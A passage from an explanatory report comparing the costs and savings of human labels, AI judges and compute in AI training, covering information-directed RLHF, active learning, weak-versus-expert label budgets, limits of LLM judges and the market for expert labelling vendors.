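1. Offline: collect all the labels on answers from the original model, fit a reward model to them, then train the main model against it.
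2. Periodic: collect 400 batches of 64 labels, train, then collect the next 400 on answers from the newly trained model. Each round trains both models again from their starting points, using all the labels so far.
3. Online: adjust the existing reward model and main model after every batch of 64 labels.
4. Information-directed: work online, but show people the two answers whose comparison should teach the reward model most.

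The last two methods both sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The online method picked two of those answers at random, so any difference in results between the two methods comes mainly from how they chose the pair.

The researchers measured each method's win rate, the average probability that its answers would beat the original model's on 1,000 unseen prompts. The other three methods did much better than offline training, and the information-directed one did best. Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that information-directed training reached with 20,000.

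A reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences, supplied all of these labels in place of people. It computed the probability that a person would prefer each answer and chose between them at random with those probabilities, so the labels for close calls were noisy. The researchers used a large model to make the simulated preferences more complex than the models learning them. But the same reward model also measured the win rates, and unlike human labellers it was available at any hour and not subject to fatigue over long or difficult pairs.

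### How the system chooses and learns

The reward model is a large network with small networks, called heads, attached to its end. The main head produces the score used in training. Asghari and colleagues added 100 more heads, each combining a fixed random network with a trained one. The random networks differ, so the heads give different scores until training on labels brings the scores closer together. The added heads increase the parameter count by less than 5%.

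Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. For each pair, every head of the reward model outputs a probability that a person would prefer the first answer, and the system picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most. If half the heads output 0.9 and half output 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If they all output 0.5, the variance is zero. The rule therefore avoids pairs that all the heads rate as toss-ups, where another label would improve the reward model little.

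One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which differ in meaning, so a person's choice between them is informative.

After each batch, the main model changes its parameters θ in this direction:

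(p − ½ + ε) × ∇ ln π(Y | X) − β × ∇ KL

π(Y | X) is the probability that the model gives answer Y to prompt X, and ∇ is the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. The reward model supplies p, the probability that a person would prefer Y to the other answer in the pair. KL measures how far the model's word choices, summed over the answer, have moved from those of a running average of its recent versions. The constant β sets how strongly the rule resists that movement.

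The small positive term ε keeps training stable. Each pair enters the rule twice, once in each order. If p is 0.7 for the better answer, the two signals without ε are +0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.01, for example, they become +0.21 and −0.19, so the rule encourages slightly more than it discourages. Without ε, performance improved for a while and then collapsed, as in earlier online methods. Returning to a version from before the collapse, or training more slowly to postpone it, gave worse results than adding ε.

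### The projection to a million labels

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. They fitted this curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w(n) is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The model matches the original at n = a, and its win rate approaches 100% faster when b is larger.

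Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n chosen ones is proportional to n raised to the power b₁/b₀, where b₁ belongs to the information-directed method and b₀ to the offline one. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b₁/b₀ is about 2.2. If the saving at 20,000 labels were still tenfold but the ratio were 2, the saving at a million would be 500-fold. At a ratio of 1.8, it would be about 230-fold.

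The projection also goes far beyond the data. A million labels is five times the number of training prompts, and a billion is 5,000 times. It holds only if offline training keeps approaching a 100% win rate, but Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers got worse when optimized too strongly against a fixed reward model. If offline training levels off below the online result, no number of offline labels would match it, and the size of the saving would be meaningless. The experiment, which used simulated labels, supports a saving of about ten times.

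### 313 rounds or eight

Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. The periodic method collects 25,600 labels a round, so it needs eight rounds for 200,000. The table shows how long the rounds take if work continues around the clock and each batch comes back after one day or one hour. It also lists the number of answers the models must generate, calculated from the procedures Asghari and colleagues describe.

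| Method | Labels | Rounds | One day per round | One hour per round | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 200,000 | 1 | 1 day | 1 hour | 800,000 |
| Periodic | 200,000 | 8 | 8 days | 8 hours | 2.2 million |
| Information-directed | 20,000 | 313 | 313 days | 13 days | 640,000 |

The periodic row slightly overstates what that method needs. The method outperformed offline training, so it would need fewer than 200,000 labels, and perhaps fewer than eight rounds, to reach the same win rate.

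Information-directed training generates 32 answers per label, 16 for the prompt that receives the label and 16 for a second prompt used only to train the main model. Offline training generates four per label. The information-directed method still generates fewer answers in total because it uses a tenth as many labels. This count excludes the compute used to train on the answers, but the extra sampling is clearly not what makes the method compute-intensive.

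Retraining from scratch takes more compute. Over eight rounds, the periodic method processes about 4.6 times as many batches as a single training run on the same labels. Retraining from scratch after every batch of 64 would mean 313 rounds and 49,141 batches processed instead of 313. Adjusting the existing models avoids that extra work, which makes such short rounds feasible.

Suppose a label takes two minutes at $50 an hour, so it costs about $1.67. The information-directed method then saves $300,000 in labour compared with offline training but needs 312 more rounds, a saving of about $960 per extra round. If waiting for a round costs the developer more than that, offline collection is cheaper. At the delay cost of $1,000 an hour assumed in the first section's example, even a one-hour turnaround per round would slightly more than cancel the saving.

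This calculation assumes the developer can find enough people to keep to the schedule. One periodic round contains 853 hours of labelling, which would occupy 107 people for an eight-hour day. Ten people would need 83 working days to give 200,000 labels, however the developer divided them into rounds. The same ten could finish a batch of 64 in about 13 minutes, and all 20,000 labels in 67 hours each, if they stayed on call while the model updated between batches. Online collection can therefore save time as well as labour when labellers are scarce but respond quickly. It takes most of a year if an outside company supplies the labels and returns each batch the next day.

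Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds, to 32 for 20,000 labels at 640 labels per batch, but the labeled outputs would come from an older version of the model. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic collection helps more when rounds are shorter, so some of the saving in labels would probably disappear.

### Uncertainty or contrast

Other recent experiments give conflicting evidence on whether uncertain pairs are the right ones to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated answers to each prompt with 30 different models and tested several rules for picking which two answers an AI judge would compare. They used the judge's labels to train a reward model and also to train a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO).

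For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. Two rules that selected pairs with a large predicted difference in quality raised it by 12.0 and 12.7 points. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better results than 60,000 random ones. For training a reward model, uncertain and random pairs did about equally well, and the large-difference rules needed about 40,000 labels to match the full original dataset.

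Asghari and colleagues' method may work because it trains the reward model and the main model on mostly different pairs. People label the uncertain pairs, which improve the reward model. The main model then learns partly from those pairs but mostly from pairs of the answers that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest, which need no human labels. They also report that versions of their online method without a reward model were not competitive. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly, but it fits both results.

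Generating answers from 30 models takes a lot of compute. Choosing 10,000 pairs to label requires generating 300,000 answers, while 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method saves labels rather than compute, and suggest running only selected models.

The results were less encouraging when every answer came from the model being trained. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested selection in online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The selection rule picked the prompts whose answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. It gave no consistent advantage over random pairs. In one test of harmlessness, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons, while the model trained on selected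 pairs did so in 66%. Answers from a single small model may not differ enough for selection to find useful contrasts.

Selection also raised the time for each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. At that rate, 313 cycles would take nearly 16 hours instead of 47 minutes. The extra 15 hours would hardly matter if people took a day to label each batch, but with an AI judge they could be most of the elapsed time.

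Selected pairs did protect one weak model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained on random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may make fragile training more stable but is hard to recommend as a default.

Methods that use only a few rounds have shown smaller gains. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for exploring kinds of answers that past comparisons had covered poorly. After three rounds, its win rate on held-out prompts was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO and 73.2% for the best rival method. Doubling the weight on exploration lowered the win rate to 72.4%. A reward model, rather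 than people, gave the labels.

#### Uncertainty that matters

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, November 2026) studies a related problem outside language. A system has a large record of behaviour in mazes or by a simulated running robot, but no rewards, and must choose which situations to have scored. To choose, the paper's method, SURE, multiplies how uncertain the reward model is about a situation by how likely that situation is to lead to others that currently look valuable.

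SURE reached 95% of the performance available with full labelling after scoring between 0.15% and 3.17% of situations, depending on the task. In the largest maze it needed 0.15%, or about 6,000 labels. Choosing situations by uncertainty alone needed 2.79%, hardly better than the 2.88% for random choice, because many of the uncertain situations were far from any good route. Uncertainty alone worked much better for the running robot, where the second quantity was less informative.

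The environment's reward function supplied these labels, so they arrived without delay. The basic procedure refits the reward model and retrains the policy after every label. If people gave 6,000 labels one at a time, with an hour between them, the process would take 250 days.

### Expert labels for advertisements

The clearest recent evidence from human labelers comes from content moderation at Google. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), Krause and Chang describe training models to recognize ads that break the company's rules, such as clickbait. A model not yet trained for this task labels a large collection of ads as breaking the rules or not. The system then groups similar ads, finds groups where the two categories overlap, and sends experts pairs of nearly identical ads that the model labeled differently. Some of the experts' labels train the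 next version of the model, and the rest test it.

The researchers compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the easier task, the model with 3.25 billion parameters scored 0.36 after training on crowd labels and 0.56 after six rounds of selected expert labels. On the harder task, it scored 0.23 with crowd labels and 0.38 after five rounds of expert labels. A model with 1.8 billion parameters gained almost nothing on either task.

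The ten-thousandfold saving in the title refers to larger models in production. The published experiments used about 400 labelled ads for training and 250 for testing on the easier task, and about 250 and 150 on the harder one. If two experts rated each ad, they made about 1,300 judgments on the easier task and 800 on the harder one, or 77 and 125 times fewer than the crowd made. On the easier task, the experts would therefore save money as long as each of their judgments cost less than 77 times as much as a crowd label.

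The labels also improved, so selection does not account for all of this. The crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.78. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. Experts would also have had to label a random set of ads to separate the two effects.

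Still, selection probably contributed. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so 400 random ads would contain fewer than four examples, whereas about 40% of the selected ads broke the rules. Selection is especially useful for finding rare cases like these. It took only five or six rounds, so even a week's wait for each would have added up to less than two months.

### When the saving shrinks

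Choosing what to label by uncertainty works only if the system estimates its uncertainty well. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method chose by disagreement among three reward models and sometimes did worse than random choice. A hundred heads measure disagreement more finely, but they all rely on the same large network. If that network misses a distinction that matters to people, the heads are likely to agree, and the system won't request labels for it.

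The chosen items may also take longer to judge. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes three common assumptions: each item has one true label, the labeller always gives it, and every item costs the same to label. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) disputes the third, because a project's budget for experts is really a budget of their time. *CAL-Log* (Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya, 2026) makes the same objection and proposes a selection method that accounts for human effort.

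Active learning may save less time than the reduction in labels implies, because the examples it selects can take people longer to judge. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people corrected a computer's outlines of objects in images. Later rounds took them longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the sentences on which the AI was least confident took people about 1.7 times as long as the average sentence. At that rate, a tenfold reduction in labels would reduce the hours of work about sixfold.

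However, items the model is uncertain about don't always take longer to label. Choosing between "positive" and "neutral" takes less thought than choosing between two answers that mean the same thing. Developers can also make labeling faster, for example by giving experts a tentative machine label to correct. According to the biodiversity review, this saves time in addition to any time saved by selecting which items to label.

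Mistakes by labellers reduce the saving further. If people choose the wrong answer with probability e, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², by a standard approximation. An error rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many labels, and one of 30% requires 6.25 times as many. Suppose people make mistakes on 10% of random pairs but 30% of selected ones. Each selected label is then worth a quarter as much as it would be at the 10% error rate, and the tenfold saving falls to 2.5-fold. If selected pairs also take 1.7 times as long to label, the developer saves only about a third of the human hours and still has to wait for 313 rounds.

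Sending hard items to more reliable people can help, but it takes more computation. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compared methods that choose both an item and the person to label it. Random choice took the least computing time, while a method that scored every item-person pair took much longer.

Cheap AI labels also weaken the case for selection. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hostile comments on TikTok, found that 25,974 labels from GPT-5.2 trained a classifier about as well as 3,800 human ones. The AI labels cost $43, or less than a fifth of a cent each. At that price, avoiding 180,000 labels would save about $300, compared with $300,000 at the human rate assumed above.

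## AI judges and expert labels: how far one replaces the other

An AI judge can label a short comment for a fraction of a cent, so developers wouldn't need expert labels if the AI's were as good. How good they need to be depends on their use. A model can learn from labels that are often wrong, but when labels are used to measure a model's quality, any error they share will bias the measurement.

### The first cost claims

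In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to judge which of two answers was less harmful, producing about 183,000 comparisons. The reward model still learned helpfulness from about 135,000 human comparisons, so the method removed only one of two kinds of human labelling.

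In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) estimated that, at the prices of the time, having GPT-4 compare two summaries cost about 6 cents, while a commercial labelling service would have charged about 67 cents. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. These figures are for ordinary labellers reading short texts. On specialist work a human label costs far more, but the AI's verdict may also be less reliable.

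### Splitting a budget between weak and expert labels

Mallen and Belrose measured the best way to divide a labelling budget when an expert label costs $1 and a weak one costs 10 cents. The dollar is only a unit, since the problems they had in mind need expert labels that cost orders of magnitude more. Their tasks were yes-or-no questions adapted from standard tests of reading, science and common sense. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the weak labels, and the tests' answers served as expert labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the weak labels first and then on the expert ones.

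With $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best. A budget of $64 pays for 64 expert labels or 640 weak ones, and 64 examples were too few to teach the model the task. Between $256 and $512, a mixture of weak and expert labels worked best, because that budget can buy more weak labels than the model can learn from, and the remaining money is better spent on expert labels. From $1,024 upwards, the budget could buy enough expert labels to train the model almost fully without weak ones.

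The table gives average accuracy on three of the tasks. In the second version of the method, the prompt for each question included two weakly labelled examples. In the third, the experts labelled the items the model was least certain about after learning from the weak labels.

| Budget | Weak share of labels, basic method | Basic method | Two examples in the prompt | Expert labels chosen by uncertainty |
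|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

On a $257 budget, a 90% share of weak labels means about 1,220 weak labels and 135 expert ones, so each kind takes about half the money. At $1,025, the weak labels take only about 4% of the budget. The accuracy gained per extra dollar also falls quickly as the budget grows. With the basic method, going from $257 to $1,025 costs about $150 per percentage point of accuracy, and going from there to $4,097 costs about $610 per point.

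Choosing expert labels by uncertainty gave the best result only at the $257 budget, where it led by two points, about as much as results varied between runs. At the two lowest budgets the developer buys no expert labels, so there are none to choose. At the highest budget there is no first stage of training to show what the model is unsure about. A gain this small would rarely justify a long pause in training while the experts work.

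The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct answers on which Mallen and Belrose trained the weak labeller. At $1 each, these would cost almost twice their largest budget. Their results therefore apply best to a developer who already has a cheap labeller, such as a general-purpose model. A better labeller makes mixing less useful, because weak labels alone then achieve more. The advantage of mixing shrank when a 4-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels.

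Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 1,024 expert labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's earlier training may have made the exam unusually easy for its model. If the pattern holds, cheap labels will matter less for training large models.

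### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

A judge's errors matter more in evaluation, where they can give a better model a lower score than a worse one. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Two newer models get the same 80 right, plus 5 and 10 of the other 20, for totals of 85 and 90. The first model matches the judge on the 80 questions and on 15 shared mistakes, so it scores 95. The second shares only 10 mistakes with the judge, so it scores 90.

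Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a judge reverses the whole ranking whenever every model it grades is strictly better in this way. Real rankings are distorted less, but they still change. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, yet grading the exam's top ten models against its answers put them in a very different order from the one the correct answers give.

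A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with them on a share r of outputs, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). GPT-4 reached 85% agreement with experts on a test of chatbots, and at that level the scores would have to differ by more than 30 percentage points.

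Developers can try to correct an AI judge's known biases, such as a preference for long answers, but this can make its judgments worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length. It helped on a dataset where length was misleading, but on a set of machine-written summaries, where length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores, it made the judge worse at identifying the best summaries.

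A more general approach is to measure the judge's total error on a sample that experts have also labelled. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 outputs. On a random 500 that experts check as well, the judge accepts 82% and the experts accept 75%, so the judge is seven points too generous, and the corrected score is 73%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its refined form, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better under their assumptions. It can replace at most this many expert labels with one:

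1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts on the evaluated model's outputs. A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of about 2, and 0.9 gives about 5.

Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The developer then needs at least half as many expert labels as without a judge, even if judge labels are free and unlimited. As an extreme example, if the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with experts 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't show which outputs are wrong.

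The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts on a random sample of outputs, and corrections that use only those verdicts, not the content of the questions. It also assumes that judging the task is about as hard as doing it. When judging is much easier, as recursive reward modelling assumes, the saving can be larger. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert labels to a quarter.

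In tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark, AI judges could reduce the number of expert labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model that was five points less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Sampling separately from easier and harder groups of questions also made little difference.

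### The cost boundary for an audit

Judge calls are not free, so a developer also needs to know when they pay for themselves. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derived a condition for this in October 2026. The developer wants to estimate what share of a model's outputs is correct. Experts can label a random sample directly, or they can label a sample that reveals how often the judge is wrong, after which the judge labels many more outputs. The second plan is cheaper if

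(√A + √((c_L / c_H) × D))² < θ(1 − θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the true share of outputs that are correct.
- c_H is the price of one human label, and c_L is the price of one judge call.
- s is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts.
- α is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts.
- q = sθ + α(1 − θ) is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts.
- A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)² measures the uncertainty left by checking the judge against people. Dividing it by the number of human labels gives their contribution to the variance of the estimate.
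- D = q(1 − q) / (s − α)² does the same for the number of judge calls.

The variance of a direct audit is θ(1 − θ) divided by the number of human labels. The required precision therefore cancels out when plans are compared, so a plan that is cheaper for a rough estimate is also cheaper for a precise one. A and D grow rapidly as s and α get closer, because the judge then distinguishes less well between correct and wrong outputs.

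In the two audits below, a human label costs $10 and a judge call costs 10 cents. The target standard error in both is two percentage points.

| | Judge halves the bill | Judge raises the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs (θ) | 50% | 90% |
| Correct outputs accepted (s) | 93% | 98% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (α) | 7% | 52% |
| Agreement with experts | 93% | 93% |
| A | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| D | 0.338 | 0.291 |
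| Left side of the condition | 0.126 | 0.191 |
| Right side, θ(1 − θ) | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Experts only | 625 labels, $6,250 | 225 labels, $2,250 |
| With the judge | 263 labels and 5,157 calls, $3,150 | 417 labels and 5,890 calls, $4,760 |

The judge agrees with experts 93% of the time in both cases. In the second, it does so mostly by accepting nearly everything a good model produces, and it misses more than half of the wrong outputs. A alone is larger than the right side, so the plan would not be worthwhile even if judge calls were free.

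The formula also omits the work of finding the chosen number of correct and wrong outputs, since nobody knows beforehand which are which. The second case requires about 118 wrong outputs. If one output in ten is wrong, experts would have to read almost 1,200 to find that many.

A different correction can make the judge worth using in the second case. The method that Dorner and colleagues analyse uses a random sample, so each expert label gives information about both the model's score and the judge's errors. By their formula, the second audit would need about 166 expert labels and 1,110 judge calls if the developer knew the best weight to give the judge. That would cost about $1,770, a fifth less than using experts alone. The October boundary therefore applies to only one way of correcting a judge, and a developer who fails it should check the other method before rejecting the judge.

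Choi and colleagues tested their condition by having eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 hard exam questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings reduced the number of human labels needed. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, reduced it by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. No pairing reduced the number of labels needed for questions that included images.

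For the six successful pairings, the break-even price of a human label, above which the judge saves money, ranged from 9 cents to $21.55, and four of the six were below $1. An expert label usually costs more than $1, so the price of judge calls rarely determines whether a judge is worth using. In the other 50 pairings, the judge was so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones that cheaper compute would not have helped.

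### Judging research proposals

Judges are easy to test on exam questions because the answers are known. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies a task without known answers, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

Reliable labels took a lot of human work. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterward for judgments they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

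The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the results are weak evidence about which model is the better judge.

An AI judge with 60% accuracy would save experts hardly any time. Suppose a developer wants to know how often one system's proposals beat another's, and the true rate is about half. If the judge is equally accurate whichever system's proposal is better, its correlation with the experts is 0.2, and by Dorner and colleagues' formula it could replace at most 4% of the expert labels.

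The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could talk to a colleague and change their minds, while each model answered alone. A commenter on *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to overweight how directly each one answered it.

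In some safety research, a program can check the result. In one project at Anthropic, AI agents proposed ways to fix specific faults in a model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and measured the result on safety benchmarks. The scores showed which methods worked, so the agents could try many ideas without waiting for a person. Compute replaced human judgment here, except in designing the benchmarks.

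### Labellers who rely on the AI

All these corrections assume the human labels are right, or at least that their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Many labelling platforms now show people an AI's suggested label to accept or correct. A hurried labeller can accept every suggestion, and the results look like human labels.

This hides the errors that the correction is supposed to find. In the earlier example, the judge was seven points too generous, and the corrected score was 73%. If the labellers saw the judge's verdicts and fixed only a fifth of its mistakes, the measured error would be 1.4 points and the corrected score would be 78.6%. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the wrong figure look more precise.

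Paying labellers for accuracy does little to stop them from copying the AI. If the AI is wrong on 2% of items, a labeller who copies it is already 98% accurate, so careful work can add only two points. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the payment needed to keep people working carefully grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules based only on accuracy can slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

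In a simple case that illustrates the theory, catching a share e of the AI's errors takes the labeller effort worth e²/2. Getting labellers to catch 80% of errors then requires a payment of 8 per correct label if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, although the effort is worth only 0.32 in both cases.

Their solution is to deliberately show a wrong suggestion on a small random share of items and pay labellers a bonus for each one they correct. Ordinary test questions work less well because the AI answers most of them correctly, so a labeller who copies it still passes. In the same example, planting errors in 5% of items and paying a bonus of 16 for each correction would also lead people to catch 80% of errors. The bonuses would cost an average of 0.64 per item on top of base pay, and this would stay the same as the AI improved.

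The planted errors have to look natural, or labellers will check only the suspicious items. Yin and colleagues recommend mixing artificial errors with real mistakes that people corrected in the past, which are hard to recognize as planted but limited in number. When estimating results, the developer has to discard the labels on items with planted errors, because the suggestions for those items were false.

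In simulations, planting errors and choosing items by uncertainty together cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on opinion-survey data and 70% on protein data. The simulated labellers were formulas that responded to pay exactly as the theory predicts. They all had the same ability, and they knew how often the AI was wrong and how often to expect a planted error. Real labellers may differ on all of these points, so the evidence that the combined method saves money is stronger than the evidence for how much it saves.

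### Where to send the human checks

The remaining question is which outputs people should label. Ye and Lyu use a rule from survey statistics for dividing labels among several tasks. Each task gets labels in proportion to

√(importance × remaining variance / price of a label)

The remaining variance is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions cannot explain. Across the 68 questions in one survey, it ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the questions were equally important and equally expensive to label, the one with the most remaining variance would get about 3.2 times as many labels as the one with the least. Developers don't know the remaining variance in advance, so the method estimates it from the labels as they arrive and adjusts the allocation.

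The saving of up to 22.7% mentioned in the first section came from simulated data. On the real survey, the method needed at most 4.5% fewer labels than an even allocation to match its results. The benefit is larger when tasks differ in importance and price as well as difficulty.

The evaluated model's confidence can also guide which answers experts check, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and had simulated experts check 200 of them. When they allocated the checks in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. An ordinary random sample would need about 250 labels for the same precision. Checking the same number in every group nearly doubled the error, to 4.56 points, because it used too many labels on small groups. Asking a model for its confidence costs almost nothing, so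 this method can reduce the total cost even where an AI judge would increase it.

People can also give cheaper kinds of judgment. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a content moderator who can either investigate a post fully or quickly say which of two AI risk assessments seems closer to the truth. The paper shows that a budget must include some full investigations, because without them the estimate may settle on the wrong value however many comparisons the developer buys. Quick comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price.

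More computing power would not remove the need for those trusted labels. In *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, Makrehchi (2025) imagines a developer with a few human labels who tries every possible labelling of a larger collection, trains a model on each and keeps the model that best predicts the human labels. With two categories, n items have 2ⁿ possible labellings, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Actual training does not need such an exhaustive search, because a large model has already learned a great deal before it is given any labels. That earlier learning is why 10 examples were enough for GPT-4o mini, but someone still had to supply the 10 correct answers, and many more to verify that the model had learned the right task.

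## What AI companies pay for human judgment and for compute

Many developers buy expert labels from specialist vendors, and three of the largest together took in about $2.75 billion in 2025. Developers and their parent companies spend far more on computing. But labels can cost more than the compute for a final training run, so which resource is more expensive depends on how much of the computing is counted.

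### The market for expert labels

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits professionals to write and grade training material for AI. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of the half-year revenue, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses.

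Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of those documents. That would be about $409 million for the half-year, or $2.3 million a day. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reported that by August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day each, less than three hours' pay at $50 an hour, so many of them probably work part-time.

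Larger figures for Mercor are annualized, which means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) gives $2 billion, and the research firm Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. These figures indicate fast growth, but customers have not yet spent that much in any one year.

Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that Surge AI, an older vendor, had annualized revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, mostly because of demand from about a dozen leading AI developers. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Scale AI took in $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Some of Scale's revenue comes from building AI applications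 for businesses and governments rather than from labelling.

The vendor Handshake has estimated that several leading AI companies spend nearly $1 billion a year on human data, according to 黄 (2026) in *本周AI项目推荐*, who does not make clear whether that means each or all together. Mercor alone was receiving foundation-model revenue at a rate of over $1.1 billion a year, so the figure makes more sense for each company.

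Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. Forbes put the spending of the six largest at about $500 million a year, an average of $83 million each. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the estimate and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate is therefore rough, and it excludes what these developers pay Chinese experts.

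#### Hourly rates

Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An advertisement that led one out-of-work writer to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

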